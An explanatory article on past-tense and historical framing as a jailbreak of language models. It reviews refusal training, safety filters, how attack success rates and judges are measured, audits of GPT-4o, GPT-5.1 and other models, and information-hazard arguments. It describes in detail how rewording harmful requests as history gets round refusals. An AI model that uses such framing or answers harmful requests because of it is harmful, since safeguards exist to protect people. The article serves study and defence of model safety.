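# Historical knowledge in language models as a way around refusals, and why safety filters can miss it

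## How models store knowledge and how they learn to refuse

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text a word or part of a word at a time. It learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it about the past, including a good deal about how people once did harmful things. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests. Historical framing means rewording a request for help as a question about the past. Published tests have found that models often answer a request framed this way after refusing the same request put directly. The safety filters that developers place around a model may also let the exchange through.

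Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training does not erase a model's underlying knowledge. If it did, reframing a request could not bring that knowledge out.

### Facts in the weights

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network works through the whole collection of text, predicting what comes next in each passage. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation a little more likely. The weights come to hold facts without anyone entering them, because a sentence that ends in the date of a shipwreck is easier to complete if the weights somehow hold the date. After enough text, they hold a great many such facts. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights without looking anything up.

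A language model can store a fact without being able to produce it on request. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and other details, and pretraining small models only on their biographies. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had a single biography, always in the same order, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They answered 96.6% correctly when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order.

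Varied biographies helped because they led the model to link each fact to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the network's internal state at successive points in the biography. When the model had learned from one biography per person, the classifier was about 2% accurate until just before the employer appeared, which suggests that the model relied on all the preceding sentences to recall the employer. When the model had learned from varied biographies, the classifier was close to 100% accurate right after the name, which is usually all that a question supplies. By the same reasoning, many different questions should easily retrieve facts about a famous disaster with hundreds of accounts in different words, but not a detail that survives in one old document.

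Models have grown much larger since then. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in 13 recent models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, with two phrasings in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. Letting these models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

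Rarity and the direction of the question caused most of the recall failures. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts, respectively. Simply rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) seems to conflict with that last result. It found that the phrasing of a question alone could change a model's reliance on memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. However, the models in that study were also given a statement that contradicted the memorised answer, so the phrasing affected which of the two sources they relied on. A question about the past without such a statement is closer to what Calderon and colleagues tested. They used short encyclopedic facts, and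 procedures may behave differently, but rephrasing a request as history most likely leaves a well-documented fact about as easy for a model to recall as before. If a model refuses one version of the request and answers the other, the rephrasing probably affected its refusal behaviour rather than its recall.

### Training a model to refuse

A freshly pretrained model continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful ones. Developers teach it to do both in a second stage, called post-training. The part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training.

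The standard training method goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI paper about making GPT-3 more useful. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests among the prompts, add refusals to the example answers, and reward the model for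 refusing.

Human raters are slow and expensive, and models now do much of the rating. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's version in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and which gave harmful answers to harmful requests. They had it criticise and rewrite those answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human rankings for harmlessness. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as a major trend, much cheaper than human feedback and about as good on benchmarks.

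The helpful-only model has been pretrained and taught to follow instructions, but not to refuse, so it supplies the content it has learned when asked.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the classic refusal training that OpenAI moved away from for GPT-5. This training treats each request as either safe, in which case the model should comply fully, or unsafe, in which case it should refuse. The model therefore learns when to refuse more than it learns which content is dangerous, and its decision depends heavily on the intent a request appears to show. The paper calls this brittle. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one request but refused another that asked for the same information in a more suspicious tone.

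So far, changing the training method has not removed the weakness. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models of eight or nine billion weights to refuse, using three methods: plain examples, examples with written reasoning, and preferences between answers. No method made refusal independent of a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

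### What the training leaves in place

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) notes that post-training, the stage in which models learn to refuse, uses a small dataset compared with pretraining and often changes the weights only modestly. This suggests that most of the stored knowledge survives, and researchers who have looked inside models find that it does.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They gave a model a true statement and a false one, copied pieces of the network's internal activity from the first run into the second, and recorded which pieces switched its output from "false" to "true". Those pieces indicate where the model stores the fact. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, maps of these locations before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of facts. Post-training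 added some new ways of representing facts, but the old ones still worked. The internal pattern associated with refusing, by contrast, differed between the two versions.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that models keep knowledge they have been trained not to share. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put survey questions about social values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models and compared the answers with those of real respondents. In one open model, OLMo-32B, refusals on the 29 most sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive stages of post-training, but the accuracy of the answers it still gave did not fall. Across the models, the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers when it refused were slightly closer to the survey data than the answers it gave freely. That average advantage disappeared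 on a broader set of 222 questions, and the questions concerned opinions rather than technical instructions, so the study supports this view but does not settle whether it holds for dangerous knowledge. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reaches a similar view from models' internals, describing alignment added after pretraining as a shallow control on top of a deep model.

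A developer who wants the knowledge itself gone has to do something else, such as filtering the pretraining text.

### Three places where an answer can stop

In January 1919 a storage tank burst in Boston and sent a wave of molasses through the streets, killing 21 people. Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the tank failed and gets no useful answer.

The model may lack the knowledge. A small model might have been trained on only passing mentions of the flood, in which case it will give a vague answer or make up a cause. A larger one might have the cause in its weights and still fail to retrieve it, which looks the same to the person asking.

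The model might instead decline with an apology, even though it could give the explanation, because a question about how a structure failed and killed people resembles requests that its refusal training covered. This would be over-refusal, since the question is acceptable.

Even when the model answers well, a filter can block the exchange. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that judges the request, the answer or both. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters of this kind at Anthropic. One of them rescores the answer as each new piece of text arrives and can cut it off mid-sentence. In their automated tests, the system refused 14% of attempts to get past its safeguards without the filters and over 95% with them.

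In its account of the International AI Safety Report, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that developers commonly combine refusal training with filters. A harmful answer therefore reaches a user only if the model has the knowledge, the model gives it, and any filter lets it through. Testing a model without its filters covers only the first two conditions. A model that gives no harmful answer in a test may have been trained to refuse, or it may lack the knowledge.

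### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work on only one request. Sharma and colleagues worry most about "universal" jailbreaks, which draw detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field, because a novice attempting something complicated would need many correct answers in a row.

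To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers collect a model's answers to a list of harmful requests. A judge, which can be a person, a model or a rule, then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attempts. A request that succeeds once in fifty tries normally counts the same as one that succeeds all fifty times.

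The choice of judge can almost entirely determine a jailbreak's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on three small open models. One method succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a rule that checks only for stock refusal phrases, but on 2.7% according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read a sample of 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping. Neither type of judge is always stricter than the other types, since a different method scored zero with a purpose-trained classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

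Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. If a system truly gives harmful content on a share α of requests, the rate one should expect to measure, with one answer per request, is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems each fail on half of the requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system wrongly looks safer. The list of requests can also mislead. In one published set of ten "harmful" political requests, they found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy the set was meant to test.

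Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. Real attempts are rarely so uniform, but the effect on published numbers is large. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had only one.

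## What tests of historically framed requests have found

Two studies supply most of the public evidence on historical framing. The first tested models from 2024, and the second tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. In both, models gave harmful answers much more often to requests about the past than to direct requests for help. The size of the difference is harder to establish because the figures depend on the number of tries per request, the judge and the choice of requests.

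### The first measurement

Andriushchenko and Flammarion made the first systematic measurement in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each one as a question about the past. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they could generate up to 20 rewordings of each request. The model under test answered the rewordings, and the request counted as a success if the judge found at least one harmful answer. The researchers left out other known tricks that would have raised the success rate, because they wanted to expose a gap in refusal training rather than build the strongest possible attack.

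Three judges assessed each answer. GPT-4 rated it from 1 to 10 according to how fully it broke the rules and met the request. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, was instructed to label an answer unsafe only if it contained both harmful content and specific details. The third judge was a fixed rule that only checked for stock refusal phrases.

With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and to 88% of the same requests in the past tense. The past-tense figure was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the judge and 73% with the fixed rule. The table gives the results for all ten models, with up to 20 tries per request for the past and future tenses. GPT-4 is the judge except in the last column.

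| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, judged by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
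| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |

With 100 requests, the margin of error on each figure can reach about ten percentage points, so the order of models with similar results means little. R2D2, which had the highest figure, is a research model trained to withstand one kind of automated attack, and that training did not protect it against historically framed requests. It already answered nearly a quarter of the direct requests. Llama-3 8B, which had the lowest figure, ran with a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, whereas the other models had only their default instructions. Its result may owe as much to that instruction as to its training.

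OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. GPT-4 still judged that o1-preview gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests and o1-mini to 84%, even though an input filter blocked some requests before they reached the models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cautioned that many of these answers would have been of limited use to an attacker. Some, for example, gave general advice on writing a text when the request was for the text itself.

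All ten models date from before 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The results show that refusal training had a gap in 2024, but not how today's models behave. The researchers also closed the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on past-tense examples, so later developers had a known remedy.

### What twenty tries add

A comparison of 88% with 1% overstates the effect of the past tense if the rewordings got 20 attempts and the direct requests got fewer. Repeating a request can raise its success rate even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues, in their study of jailbreak benchmarks, sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and none succeeded in the main test. When they collected 100 answers to each unchanged request, their language-model judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

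For GPT-4o, repetition explains only a small part of the rise. A single past-tense rewording succeeded for 57% of the requests. If each direct request had an independent 1% chance of success on every try, 20 tries would succeed for only about 18% of them (1 − 0.99^20).

Some requests must have had a much lower chance of succeeding than others. If every request had matched the single-try success rate of 57% on every try, the chance of any given request failing 20 times in a row would have been 0.43^20, or about 1 in 21 million. In practice, all 100 should have succeeded within 20 tries, but only 88 did. Each try used a newly generated rewording and a newly generated answer, so bad luck cannot plausibly explain the other 12.

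The measured success rates often began to level off only after about ten tries, which suggests that the requests range from very easy to very hard rather than falling into two groups. Both numbers would also fit if 12 requests never succeeded and the other 88 each succeeded on about 65% of tries, but then the success rate would barely change after the fifth try. Difficulty varies partly with the category of harm. Some of the hardest requests might also succeed with more tries, since the success rate against GPT-4o reached 100% on a different set of 50 requests when the researchers allowed 100 tries for each.

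Someone who asks GPT-4o once about a randomly chosen request from this set would get a harmful answer 57% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Rewording the question repeatedly could produce at least one such answer for 88% of the requests, but the person asking would still have to pick it out from the others.

### How much depends on the judge

Twenty tries also give the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 5% of harmless answers has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of flagging at least one of 20 harmless answers to a request. One flag is enough for the request to count as a success, even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

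Refusals are easy to recognise, so this danger arises mostly with answers that are neither refusals nor much help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tested several judges on such answers. They collected GPT-4o mini's answers to various jailbreaks, left out those with obvious refusal phrases, and had people label 330 of the rest. The labellers counted an answer as a success only if the model had understood the harmful request and answered it completely. Of the 330 answers, 73 met that standard.

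The judging method from the 2024 experiment did poorly. Its published scores imply that it flagged 138 answers, and the human labellers agreed with only 55 of them, or about 40%. It also missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Two other methods caught none of the 73, while another caught 72 but also flagged many harmless answers.

Huang and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer the lower figures from Llama-3 70B, which had to find specific details before it called an answer unsafe. But it doesn't justify cutting the 88% for GPT-4o by the same proportion. They ran the judging method on GPT-4o mini, whereas the original experiment used the larger GPT-4. Their 330 answers also came from eleven jailbreak methods, some of which lead models to ramble or miss the point, and their standard for success was strict.

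Newer judges also disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five leading models from different companies review 6,840 answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%. Franco therefore counted an answer only if at least four of the five models agreed it was harmful.

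The benchmark consortium MLCommons had similar trouble when it built a test from published jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that language-model judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers also could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers, partly because studies define success differently and partly because some papers tested older models that may have been easier to jailbreak.

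These problems cast more doubt on the size of the past-tense effect than on its existence. In the 2024 experiment, the attack success rate rose for all ten models under all three judges. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, it rose from 0% to 9% for Llama-3 8B, the smallest increase in the experiment, and from 1% to 65% for GPT-4o.

### Past tense against future tense

Rewriting a request in the past tense also turns an instruction into a question, and shifts the subject from what the user plans to do to what other people did. Either change might make a refusal less likely, whatever historical period the request mentions.

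Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore repeated the experiment in the future tense. The success rate for GPT-4o was 61%, compared with 88% for the past tense and 1% for the direct requests, so more than two-thirds of the rise appeared without any mention of the past. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, gave harmful answers to only 5% of the future-tense requests but 53% of the past-tense ones, so nearly all of the effect on that model depended on the past tense.

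With GPT-4 as the judge, past-tense requests had a higher success rate than future-tense requests on all ten models. The other two judges' results showed the same pattern for every model except R2D2, where the future tense had the higher success rate. The gap between the tenses ranged from four percentage points for R2D2 to 49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The experiment compared the past-tense and future-tense versions only with the original direct requests. Adding a present-tense question about how other people do the same thing would show how much of the effect comes from asking a question and how much from moving it into the past. The paper's appendix also prints the past-tense rewriting instructions under the future-tense heading, apparently by mistake, so a reader cannot tell from the paper alone exactly how the researchers produced the future-tense versions. The results for the two tenses differ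 so much that the researchers probably did not use the same instructions for both.

### An audit of three newer models

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, extended the comparison to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 base prompts about threats familiar in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, home-made firearms, election interference and exam cheating. Each prompt appeared in English and in Hausa, a major West African language, and native speakers drafted the Hausa versions.

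Each prompt also came in four time framings: a direct request in the present, a question about the past, a question about the future, and a more complicated question that combined the past and the future. This gave 480 prompts, and each of the three models answered all of them, for 1,440 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, judged whether each answer was safe.

The judge rated 40.0% of the answers to direct requests as safe, compared with 15.6% for questions about the past, 57.2% for questions about the future, and 28.1% for the combined framing. The next table gives the share of safe answers for the three simpler framings, by model and language. A low number means that the model often gave harmful answers.

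| Model and language | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 16.7% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 15.0% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 8.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 16.7% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 15.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 21.7% | 48.3% | 76.7% |

Each figure is based on 60 answers, so one answer changes it by 1.7 percentage points. But the order is the same in every row, with the past least safe and the future safest, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single percentage.

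GPT-5.1 had the largest fall in safe answers, in English. It gave safe answers to 61.7% of the direct requests, the best present-tense result of any model, but to only 16.7% of the questions about the past. It was also twice as safe in English as in Hausa in the present tense, but that advantage almost disappeared in the past tense. A model's safety on direct requests was therefore a poor guide to its safety on historical ones.

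### How well the audit holds up

The most obvious difficulty is that the models answered so many of the direct requests, and 60% of those answers were unsafe, compared with 1% for GPT-4o in the 2024 experiment. Models probably didn't become that much less safe in a year and a half. The requests were different, and some were fairly mild. Cheating in an exam or tampering with an electricity meter is wrong, but developers have less reason to train a model to refuse questions about them than questions about explosives. The average therefore combines requests that models firmly refuse with others that they will answer in almost any form.

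The more relevant figure is the share of refused requests that a model answers once they concern the past. The published totals give a minimum for this share. Each framing produced 360 answers, and 144 were safe in the present tense, compared with 56 in the past tense. At least 88 of the 144 requests answered safely in the present tense, or 61%, must therefore have received unsafe answers in the past tense, even if all 56 safe past-tense answers were to requests in that group. This minimum applies to the whole mixture of topics, though, and the share could be much lower for the most dangerous ones.

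Future-tense questions drew more harmful answers than direct requests did in the 2024 experiment, but fewer in the audit. This may be partly because GPT-4o already refused 99% of the direct requests in 2024, which left almost no room for improvement, while the models in the audit refused far fewer. The audit also collected only one answer per prompt, compared with up to 20 in the earlier experiment. And because questions about the future invite speculation, a model may have given a vague prediction that the judge considered safe, rather than refusing.

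More broadly, the framings differed in more than tense. The direct versions asked for instructions, while the past and future versions asked what other people did or would do at a stated distance in time. The fall from 40.0% to 15.6% therefore measures the combined effect of these changes. Comparing the past and future versions is fairer because they resemble each other more closely, and the gap between them is even larger, at 41.6 percentage points.

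The judge also made mistakes, and the paper makes them look rarer than they were. Two human experts reviewed 270 of the answers. Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, and take the second to mean that the judge missed one violation in ten. But both percentages are shares of all 270 answers. The judge flagged 10 harmless answers and missed 26 harmful ones.

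A miss rate is usually the share of harmful answers alone that the judge failed to flag. The paper reports that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts were correct, which implies that about 195 of the 270 answers were harmful by human standards and about 75 were not. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

If the judge was equally accurate on every framing, correcting for these errors makes the effect of tense larger. The true share of harmful answers would be about 97% for the past (measured at 84%), 64% for the present (measured at 60%) and 40% for the future (measured at 43%). That assumption could easily be wrong, because an answer written as history might mislead the judge more often than a set of direct instructions would. The published error rates combine all the framings, so they can't be used to test it.

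In a second check, Said and Sani had GPT-4o rejudge 150 answers. Both GPT-4o and the original judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 40.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o rated 18.0% as safe and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26.0% as safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have been biased towards another Google model. That would make Gemini 3 Pro look somewhat safer than it was, but it gives no reason to doubt the comparison between past and future.

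Even so, the audit is good evidence that three of the leading models of late 2025 were still more permissive with questions about the past than with direct requests or questions about the future. But 60 prompts on such varied topics are too few to estimate precisely how often the models would have given seriously dangerous help.

### Evidence on models released since

Other researchers have built more elaborate attacks on the same weakness. In *TombRaider*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) linked the effect to models' ability to recall and use historical knowledge. They reported success rates of nearly 100% on six undefended models and above 55% against defences. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extended the past-tense approach to three image generators and reported success rates from 67% to 100%.

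Text models show some signs of improvement. Huang and colleagues tried eleven jailbreak methods, including past-tense rewording, on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. They scored the answers with a smaller version of their own stricter judge, which agreed with human labels on about 95% of the 330 test answers. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models than on older ones, particularly within the same family. This trend is for all eleven methods combined, so results for past-tense rewording may not have followed it closely.

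In a test from July 2026, models of the GPT-5 family refused every request that used one backward-looking framing, but one of them still gave harmful answers to about half of the requests that used a variant of that framing. One would expect this if developers train against the framings they know about and the training carries over only partly to new ones.

The 2024 experiment contains an earlier example of the same pattern. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested a known attack that uses strings of characters an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, this attack worked on 47% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense, a much simpler attack, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

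No public test appears to have put historically framed requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or the other leading text models released since the middle of 2026. Franco's study tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, using up to four families of automated attack, but historical framing was not one of them. The most similar family rewords a request persuasively once, without using the model's reply to revise it. It succeeded on 3.0% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1.

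These rates are far below those for historical framing in the two main studies, but the comparison is loose because Franco gave each rewording one attempt and required four of five judges to agree. The differences between the three models are more informative. Fable 5.1 was the newest and complied most often, so one cannot assume that a newer model resists reframing better than its predecessor. However, Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than to write those on the other two, which complicates that result.

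Maple and colleagues tested eight open models in the MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for direct requests to 18.7% across eleven attacks. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse. MLCommons keeps its list of attacks secret to stop developers from training their models to pass the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list includes historical framing.

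## Historical accounts, usable instructions and the requests most exposed

The tests of historical framing relied on judges to decide which answers were harmful. Historical accounts are harder to judge than direct instructions because an account may be ordinary scholarship or may contain everything a reader needs to repeat what people once did.

### Description, explanation and operational detail

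A historical answer can state that people did something, explain why it worked, or give operational detail. Operational detail is content specific enough to act on, such as quantities, steps or troubleshooting.

European scribes wrote with iron gall ink for more than a thousand years. Saying that they made it from oak galls and an iron salt is description, and adding that tannins from the galls react with the iron to form a dark pigment is explanation. The operational detail is the weights, the soaking time, the order of mixing and how to fix ink that comes out too pale. An ink-maker can use this detail in any tense, so "they soaked the galls for three days" is as useful as "soak the galls for three days".

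Suppose a historian finds an ink recipe in a seventeenth-century household book. A model can explain who kept such books, and why, without giving the recipe. If it transcribes the page, it provides the procedure, even though the request concerns an archival document. If it also converts the old measures, gives the ingredients their modern names and fills in a missing step, its answer is more usable than the original. That is harmless for ink, but with a dangerous procedure the extra help could matter more than the transcription.

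Explanations can also serve as instructions. The Boston molasses tank burst partly because its steel walls were too thin for the load, and one reason engineers study such failures is to learn what to change. If a harmful project failed in the past, explaining why may amount to troubleshooting for anyone who wants to try again, even if the explanation contains no steps.

The history of a weapons treaty seems much safer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. An account of who negotiated it, what each country wanted and why it left production legal would not help a reader make these weapons.

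### Where OpenAI draws the line

Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI turned these distinctions into rules in 2025, with a rubric for sorting requests and a separate threshold for judging answers.

The rubric classifies a user's message as benign, dual-use or malicious before any answer is assessed. A dual-use request has a plausible legitimate purpose, but a full answer could also help someone cause harm. One of the rubric's examples is a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe, which is dual-use because the purpose is historical but a full answer would include the recipe. A question about the politics of a bombing campaign would not fit the example, because a full answer would contain no recipe. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that intent is partly subjective and that their classifier tended to choose the harsher label.

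OpenAI's earlier policy required a model to refuse any request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The newer policy uses a threshold called "meaningful facilitation", under which an answer is unsafe if it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, the disclosure of sensitive data and ideation can all meet this threshold. A model may still give a broad overview of commonly known methods, such as those car thieves use. But if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give.

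By this standard, a model can discuss the treaty and the molasses tank freely. It should not transcribe a procedure for making something dangerous, however old the document is. An explanation of why a harmful project failed is harder to judge, because it could be general background or it could amount to troubleshooting, which counts against answering. The threshold is a matter of degree, so careful people will judge such cases differently.

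"Lowering a barrier" also implies a comparison with what the person could have done without the model. Someone who thinks historical questions are harmless can therefore accept OpenAI's threshold and argue that answers about history never cross it.

### The argument that history is harmless

The argument has three premises:

1. The information in a historical answer is already public.
2. Public information gives no added help to someone who wants to cause harm.
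3. Old methods are obsolete, so even a full account of one is no danger today.

If the information is public and public information doesn't help, the conclusion follows even if the method still works. If the method is obsolete, that would be a separate reason for the same conclusion.

The information is largely public, since models learn mostly from published text. But "public" covers everything from an encyclopedia article to a single report that few people have opened. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares a piece of information with what is already *widely* available. It also points out that many risks require several pieces of information, and that the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A model can combine pieces from separate sources in one answer, even if no published source contains them all.

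One reply is that models are least reliable on obscure details. Calderon and colleagues found that even a strong model often fails to recall facts from little-read pages. The facts a model states most reliably therefore tend to be the ones a person could most easily find elsewhere. This is reassuring about single facts, though less so as models improve, and it doesn't address the concern about combining them. The premise holds for most well-known history but fails for some specialised detail.

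### Whether public information adds help

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without details, because a capable person can work them out. Drawing attention to a particularly potent idea creates an attention hazard, even if the idea is already known.

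Pointing out the most effective ways to do harm saves an attacker a long search, because there are countless ways and most are not worth the attacker's time. The 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* applies the same reasoning to scientists who cite hazardous work that is already public. According to the article, each citation seems nearly harmless, but together they make dangerous technical details easy for everyone to find.

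Even the history of the Geneva Protocol has this problem to some degree. Lewis and colleagues report that Japan learned from the public rejection of biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful, and that this inspired Japan to develop such weapons and use them in the Second World War. The treaty contained no operational detail, but it gave the idea to a state with the resources to pursue it.

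However, these examples concern public statements, which reach people who were not looking for the idea, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person who has already thought of the question. If someone asks about a well-known method, the answer draws little new attention to it. A request to pick the most effective of many historical methods is different, because the model then does the searching for the attacker. OpenAI presumably had this kind of help in mind when it included ideation in its threshold.

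Secrecy can also do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence for safety, so fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

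Attention hazards are therefore a poor reason to refuse history in general, but they show that information isn't always safe to provide just because it's already public. How much a model adds to public sources is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tried to answer it in biology by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet, and they call any improvement "uplift".

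Early studies found that models gave people little help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a model. Later results were less reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic trial that measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

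In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test than some earlier ones, which had only eight to ten participants. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from them.

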